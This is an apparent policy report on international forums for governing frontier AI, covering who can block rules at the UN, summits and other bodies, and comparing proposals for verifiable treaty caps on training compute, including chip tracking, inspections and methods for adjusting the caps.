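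It also matters when the voting rules are set. The 1992 climate convention left its members to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus after it entered into force. Oil exporters opposed majority voting at the first conference in 1995, and the members have worked with draft rules ever since. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had put the required majorities into the treaty itself, so every country that joined had to accept them.

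## Where are rules for frontier AI being discussed, and who can block them?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no forum like the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament. As of December 2026, no international body has a mandate to negotiate binding limits on these models. Governments instead discuss the risks in several overlapping settings. In some, a single state can block a text, while in others a state that objects can only decline to endorse it.

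| Forum | Members | United States and China | What it can decide | Can one state stop a text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Experts from both | Reports, without policy advice | No, states do not approve the findings |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Both, the US at a low level | Summaries by the co-chairs, or shared understandings | In practice yes, if the text needs everyone's agreement |
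| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Both | Recommendations and treaty texts | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Both, as permanent members | Decisions that bind all UN members | Yes, any of the five permanent members |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Governments the host invites | Both, but not always as signers | Voluntary declarations | No, it can only decline to sign |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies that sign | Neither signed | Voluntary commitments | No, it can only decline to sign |
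| G7 | Seven states and the EU | United States only | Political commitments | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | The US has signed, China has not | Binding duties | Yes, for amendments |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | United States only | Shared testing methods | No, but any member can decline to take part |
| US–China dialogue | Two states | Both | Anything both accept | Yes, either one |

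### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the founding text a "minimum common denominator". Governments excluded military uses of AI from the scope of both bodies, which left autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

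The agreement did not last. On 24 September 2025, a day before the Dialogue's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's 40 members, but the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments.

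The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because these would have politicised the evidence.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, but participants did not negotiate rules. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's cyber mechanism, was one of the two co-chairs. António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the European Union warned against a race to the bottom. At a closed meeting of specialists later that month, some participants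 called the Geneva discussion abstract, although others saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance.

The preparations for Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, or help for countries that lack computing power and expertise. Most other groups put safety first. A UN negotiation on frontier AI would probably face the same demand for technology and assistance as the BWC talks.

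The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are then supposed to seek common understandings among governments, which a reluctant state could delay. But a majority in the General Assembly can renew the mandate, so the United States cannot end the Dialogue by withholding its consent, the way Russia could have ended the CCW's expert group.

The Security Council has much stronger powers and a much stronger veto. On 23 September 2026, Bengio, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei briefed a high-level meeting of the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. If the Council judged frontier AI a threat to international peace, it could require every UN member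 to adopt such standards, but any one of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could veto the resolution.

### Summits where states sign or stay out

Britain started a separate series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. The host government negotiates a declaration with the other governments attending and publishes it with the names of those that endorse it.

| Summit | Content of the declaration | United States | China |
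|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Countries will work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | Did not sign | Signed |
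| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary initiatives, mainly on sharing the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed |

The United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in 2025, but France published it with the support of about 60 countries. In a consensus forum, the American refusal would have blocked it. But a declaration without the leading AI power has little effect on frontier models, and every host knows this before drafting starts. A large state that can't block a declaration can therefore still weaken the text by hinting that it may not sign.

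The two texts that both powers signed committed them to very little. China did not sign the Seoul statement, which came closest to defining a limit. Stricter terms do not explain every absence, though. Britain also declined to sign in Paris, partly because it thought the text too vague on global governance and national security. The summits on military AI fit the pattern better, because support fell as their texts became more detailed.

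At the Seoul summit, 16 companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, although China did not sign the ministers' statement.

### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron used the same method on 9 November 2026, with governments and companies signing a single declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The next day's list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

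The signers promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also make a fairly specific promise to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Their promise on outside testing is looser, because they need only support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

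Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. China, Google, Meta and the United States did not sign it, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

The wording was easy to change. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas needing urgent results, and the version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". In the CCW, changing one word took most of a night and required Russia's agreement.

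OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the declaration, although the US government did not. This has no close parallel in the other talks; an arms manufacturer, for example, could not have joined the landmine treaty while the United States stayed out. But the US government has not promised to hold either company to the declaration, and a company can drop a voluntary commitment when a competitor ignores it.

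Macron has since argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles. The declaration contains no such condition. If large economies adopted one, staying out would become expensive, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made staying out of that treaty expensive.

### The call for a global framework within a year

In September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, with the president of the European Commission, had already asked for something more permanent. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

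On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop it within a year. But in the UN news service's wording, reproduced in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), he asked members to "begin discussions" on one, which is a far easier request to meet.

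The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the scientific panel to build this cooperation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to verify risks. But the Dialogue meets only once in the year he allowed, for a general debate. Guterres cannot give it a negotiating mandate, and he leaves office at the end of December. He also set a 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments have not started negotiating.

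### The G7, the safety institutes and the Council of Europe

The G7's members are a few allies who decide by consensus, so they can agree quickly when the United States is willing. In 2023 they adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. At the Évian summit in June 2026 they invited the heads of leading AI companies and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although officials had updated its reporting system only a month earlier.

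Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring in China, India and Russia, but the G20 also works by consensus, so any one of them could block a text.

Government institutes that test AI models formed a network in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The network gives them no authority over companies. But a treaty with technical limits would need agreed ways to measure models, and the network is one of the few places where governments are working on them.

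The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, completed the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. The United States helped negotiate the treaty and signed it under President Biden, but signing without ratifying does not make its duties binding. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They may exempt activities that protect national security. Each party also decides whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models, or deal with those companies by other means. The treaty does not limit what models can do, and an amendment adding such a limit would take effect only after every party accepted it.

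### What Washington and Beijing want

In 2025 the United States came close to rejecting global governance of AI entirely. Kratsios described existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation", and the administration's AI Action Plan criticized international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations". In February 2026 the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but Kratsios again rejected global governance at the summit.

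Since then Washington has become more willing to discuss frontier risks, but it still does not accept outside control. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release, but giving access is voluntary and the order rules out licensing. In September President Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. In November Washington sent Bessent to Paris. He was a serious choice of representative because the June order gives the Treasury a leading role in AI security, but he left without signing.

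The administration does support some international texts. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

China's proposals for AI governance centre on the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN and calls for rules based on broad participation and consensus. Its action plan of July 2025 backs both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Both documents call for human control of AI, systems for testing and grading risks, and equal access to the technology for developing countries. Neither proposes a binding limit on the capabilities of frontier models.

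China risks little by taking this position. Consensus would give it a veto over any UN rules, and equal access is partly an argument against American export controls. At the Security Council in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, criticised "high fences around a small yard", a reference to those controls. CSIS sees China's support for UN governance mainly as a way to weaken American leadership. That may be true, but China could also want protection against accidents or misuse.

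China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. By the end of July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

The United States and China have made some progress in direct talks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

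The American and Chinese statements on the AI safety channel are almost identical, but they use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) carried a White House statement that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese State Council's version of the agreement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". Neither statement contains a limit on models. A channel for incidents is still useful if, for example, an AI agent breaks into another country's networks and that country's government has to decide within hours whether it is under attack.

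### Which forums could adopt binding limits?

Four routes could lead to binding limits on frontier AI:

- **The General Assembly** could open treaty negotiations by majority vote and later adopt the text, as it did with the Cybercrime Convention. No state could block this, but the treaty would bind only those that ratified it.
- **The Security Council** could bind every country at once, if no permanent member objected.
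- **The Council of Europe** could negotiate an additional treaty, though China has no part in its work and the United States would be free to stay out.
- **The United States and China** could bind each other through a bilateral agreement, which other countries could then join.

The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue, the summits, the G7, the network of institutes and the Paris Call cannot adopt binding limits, but they can prepare definitions and tests that negotiators might use later.

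For frontier AI, refusing to join a treaty would matter more than blocking one. According to the scientific panel's report, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. A treaty that both rejected would therefore cover about a tenth of that computing power, and one that only the United States rejected would cover about a quarter. A ban on autonomous weapons still changes how the armies of participating states fight, but most countries have no frontier AI developer for a treaty to restrain.

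Countries without frontier developers can still set conditions for selling in their markets, as the European Union has done. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever the companies are based. EU governments can pass such laws by a qualified majority, so no single member has a veto. An American developer that objects can avoid the act by leaving the European market or by keeping a model for its own use elsewhere.

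## How should an agreement on frontier AI be negotiated, given this record?

A government that wanted binding limits on frontier AI would have to choose a forum, a decision rule and something to limit. It can learn from the talks on autonomous weapons, biology, space and cyber security when choosing the forum and the rule. When choosing what to limit, it can consider an essential ingredient of frontier AI that inspectors can count, which the other fields mostly lack.

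### How far the comparison holds

| Field | Capable states | Private firms | Speed of change | Telling dangerous from ordinary use | What inspectors could examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Many | Supply armed forces | Months, for software | Hard, because software decides | Vehicles, but not reliably their software |
| Biology | Many | Own many relevant sites | Years | Hard, because purpose decides | Laboratories, though cultures are easy to destroy |
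| Space | Few | Own many dual-use satellites | Years | Hard, because repair craft can attack | Orbits and debris, from the ground |
| Cyber | Many | Own most networks | Days | Hard before an attack | Very little before an attack |
| Frontier AI | Two far ahead of the rest | Build nearly all models | Months | Hard, because one model has many uses | Chips and large data centres |

The United States and China hold most of the computing power, so an agreement between their governments could cover most frontier development. Private companies do the work, but governments have negotiated limits on private industry before, as they did with chemical plants.

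Negotiators should worry most about how long talks take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 700-fold in six years, which is how long governments spent negotiating biological inspections. More countries could then afford to train a dangerous model.

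Nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the computing power used in training. Computing power is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, but negotiators can set a numerical limit on it.

They can also look for the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and another, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

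Of the rest, larger data centres are easier to find. Analysts measure a data centre's computing power in H100s, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government hid its chips.

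### The case against arms control analogies

Many researchers think arms control is a poor model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists the usual criticisms: AI is a general-purpose technology, its software is hard to monitor, and governments do not share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. It suggests that governments may need to start with confidence-building measures, which increase openness without limiting anything.

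Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ, because it can show which policies would fail. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect an AI treaty to succeed.

Limiting chips partly answers the criticism about software. It does not help once a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) have spread, because nobody can recall every copy. An agreement on training therefore has to take effect before a dangerous model exists.

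The lack of a shared view of the danger is harder to overcome. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. China could raise the same objection to a cap that froze this gap, while a cap that let China catch up would end the American lead.

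### What researchers have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit training compute. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The strictest of the four would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the loosest those above 10^27. If efficiency improves threefold a year, this thousandfold difference amounts to about six years of progress.

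The strictest proposal is a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. It would cap training compute slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval on site for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared facility. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, since models could otherwise keep improving under the cap.

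*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start these with little preparation. The other three are technical and use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A determined government could probably defeat these technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

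Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace the missing verification technology. Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to ensure none are removed. But they might also learn secrets about the models.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest one way for rivals to share monitoring equipment. Each device would contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor, though both would have to trust the casing.

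None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris Agreement, specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Finke recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

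One weakness of this plan is that the limits would apparently expire if the parties could not agree even on an extension, so a government that wanted them gone would only have to withhold its consent. Russia had the same advantage in November 2026, when the mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons was running out.

### Five routes to an agreement

| Route | Who could block it | Who could ignore it | How fast limits could change | Precedent for | Precedent against |
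|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus treaty open to all | Any state | States that do not join | Slowly, with a veto each time | Chemical Weapons Convention | Autonomous weapons talks |
| Treaty adopted by majority vote | No single state | The United States and China | By vote, if the treaty allows it | Landmine ban | Nuclear weapons ban |
| US–China agreement that others join | Either power | Other countries, unless both powers press them | At once if both agree, otherwise never | 1987 missile treaty | American withdrawal from it in 2019 |
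| Club with most computing power | The United States | China, if left out | Quickly, among few members | Australia Group | Baruch Plan |
| Framework treaty with adjustable limits | Either power, by not joining | States that do not join, unless trade rules penalise them | Within months, by vote | Montreal Protocol | 1992 climate convention |

Governments could negotiate a consensus treaty open to all, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trial inspections and a prior understanding between major powers helped them agree then, but frontier AI has neither. The most likely result is a treaty that requires little, like the Council of Europe's convention on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that this convention creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models.

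The General Assembly could adopt a treaty by majority vote over American and Chinese objections, but it would not cover most of the computing power. Its members might still have leverage that the landmine campaign lacked. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supplied chips and chipmaking equipment only to countries that accepted the limits, the major powers would find the treaty harder to ignore. However, these governments rely heavily on American protection, and supply controls would not affect chips that companies already own.

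A US–China agreement that others join needs the fewest governments to agree at the start. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would still decide by consensus. The head of its technical body could change the training cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

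Both countries would also have to approve any challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. No single state has that power under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections. They also expect that, without global enforcement, another country would catch up within a couple of years.

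Even a successful bilateral agreement can end when relations worsen or its term runs out. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

**A club of states with most computing power.** Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The United States, eight allies and any countries they invited would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so the other members could not make them without the United States. China would not be a founder, and a rival project that excluded it would give it a strong reason to train faster. The Australia Group shows that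 a club of suppliers can slow a weapons programme, but it has not made outsiders accept limits.

**A framework treaty with adjustable limits** would follow the model of the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments are binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention mainly committed states to research, and the Protocol added binding limits two years later. For AI, Finke would impose limits first and work out the conditions for lifting them afterwards, because the technology changes too quickly to wait. Negotiators would have to put the voting rule in the treaty itself to avoid a long dispute over voting like the one in the climate talks.

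The record best supports combining the last of these routes with a bilateral start. The United States and China would first settle the initial limit, the inspection terms and the method of adjustment, then open the treaty to other states. Neither government has said it wants this. Until both do, other states can work on verification and set conditions for selling AI in their markets.

### A compute limit that goes out of date

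An invented example shows why the method of adjustment matters. It rests on five assumptions:

- At signing, a model becomes dangerous if its developer trains it with 10^26 FLOP. Nobody knows the real figure.
- The treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP, which leaves a tenfold safety margin.
- The compute needed to reach the same ability falls threefold each year.
- Experts can measure this progress accurately.
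- All parties comply.

After *t* years, the dangerous level is 10^26 / 3^*t*. It falls to the cap after about 2.1 years. The threefold estimate dates from 2024 and probably understates recent progress. If the dangerous level fell sixfold each year, the cap would be obsolete after about 15 months.

Suppose first that the parties can lower the cap only by consensus, and that one government objects every year because its companies want to train larger models. The cap stays at 10^25. After three years, technical progress has reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model so much that the cap allows nearly three times that amount. The rule has become looser without the objecting government having to propose a change.

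Now suppose two thirds of the parties can change the cap. Each January, experts propose a new cap at a tenth of the level that is dangerous at the time. The parties vote six months later, and the change takes effect six months after that, which is roughly the Montreal Protocol's timetable.

| Years after signing | Dangerous level (FLOP) | Cap under consensus, with one objector | Cap under a two-thirds vote |
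|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The first cut comes just in time. But with sixfold progress, the same timetable would leave the cap too high for more than eight months of every year after the first. Voting would not be enough without faster procedures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

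Negotiators could also write annual cuts to the cap into the treaty and require a two-thirds vote to cancel one. A government that wanted a looser cap would then have to persuade others instead of just objecting. If progress slowed, the parties could vote to skip a cut that would ban harmless models.

The treaty would also have to specify who votes. Requiring separate majorities of owners and non-owners, on the Montreal Protocol's model, would still give the United States and China a veto each if they were the only owners, because a majority of two is both of them. Weighting votes by computing power would be worse, because the United States alone holds more than two thirds of it.

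A broader group of owners might work better. It could include countries that host large data centres or make essential chip equipment. The two powers would be more likely to accept this if members could vote only to adjust the cap for measured progress, using a formula both powers had approved before joining.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s take about a month to perform 10^25 operations. By the third year of the example, 1,000 H100s could reach the new cap in about the same time, in a building that might not look like a data centre in satellite images. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips already hidden when the treaty began. Governments therefore have a reason to start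 registering chips before they agree on a cap.

### Would the major powers accept it, and should anyone want it?

Major powers sometimes accept rules they cannot veto. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let other members outvote them on some questions. Russia lost the 2018 vote on investigating chemical attacks in Syria and stayed in the convention. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the United States and China may both consider frontier AI as important to their security as those weapons.

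A right to leave can partly replace a veto. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and either disable its large chip clusters or move them abroad under the council's control. Finke's four-month notice period would make losing a vote much less threatening, but it would also make the limit easier to escape. The shorter notice seems better for a first agreement, since neither power is likely to join on the stricter terms.

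A small group of founders would also face questions about legitimacy. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the executive council can amend the treaty, and other parties can only make recommendations. Brazil or Kenya could therefore be bound by new obligations it had no vote on. The problem is also practical, because inspectors would need access to every country with a large cluster of chips.

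Founders of an AI treaty could let other governments help write it, as Canada did with the landmine ban, and give later members a vote on adjustments. They would probably also have to share some of the benefits of AI. Forethought's plan, for instance, would give a financial stake to countries in good standing outside the project.

Some critics would reject any international limits. Limits could delay medical and scientific advances, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let governments monitor the employment of AI researchers. As a last resort, it would allow military attacks on data centres, including in countries that never joined.

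Scher and colleagues answer that without limits, a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon and think it would be very hard to control. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is hard to justify to others, because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025.

An agreement could set rules for frontier AI without capping training. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Inspectors enforcing this rule would still have to establish which model a developer had trained, and with what data and code. Enforcing a cap would require much of the same equipment, so governments could develop and test it together before deciding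 whether to limit training.
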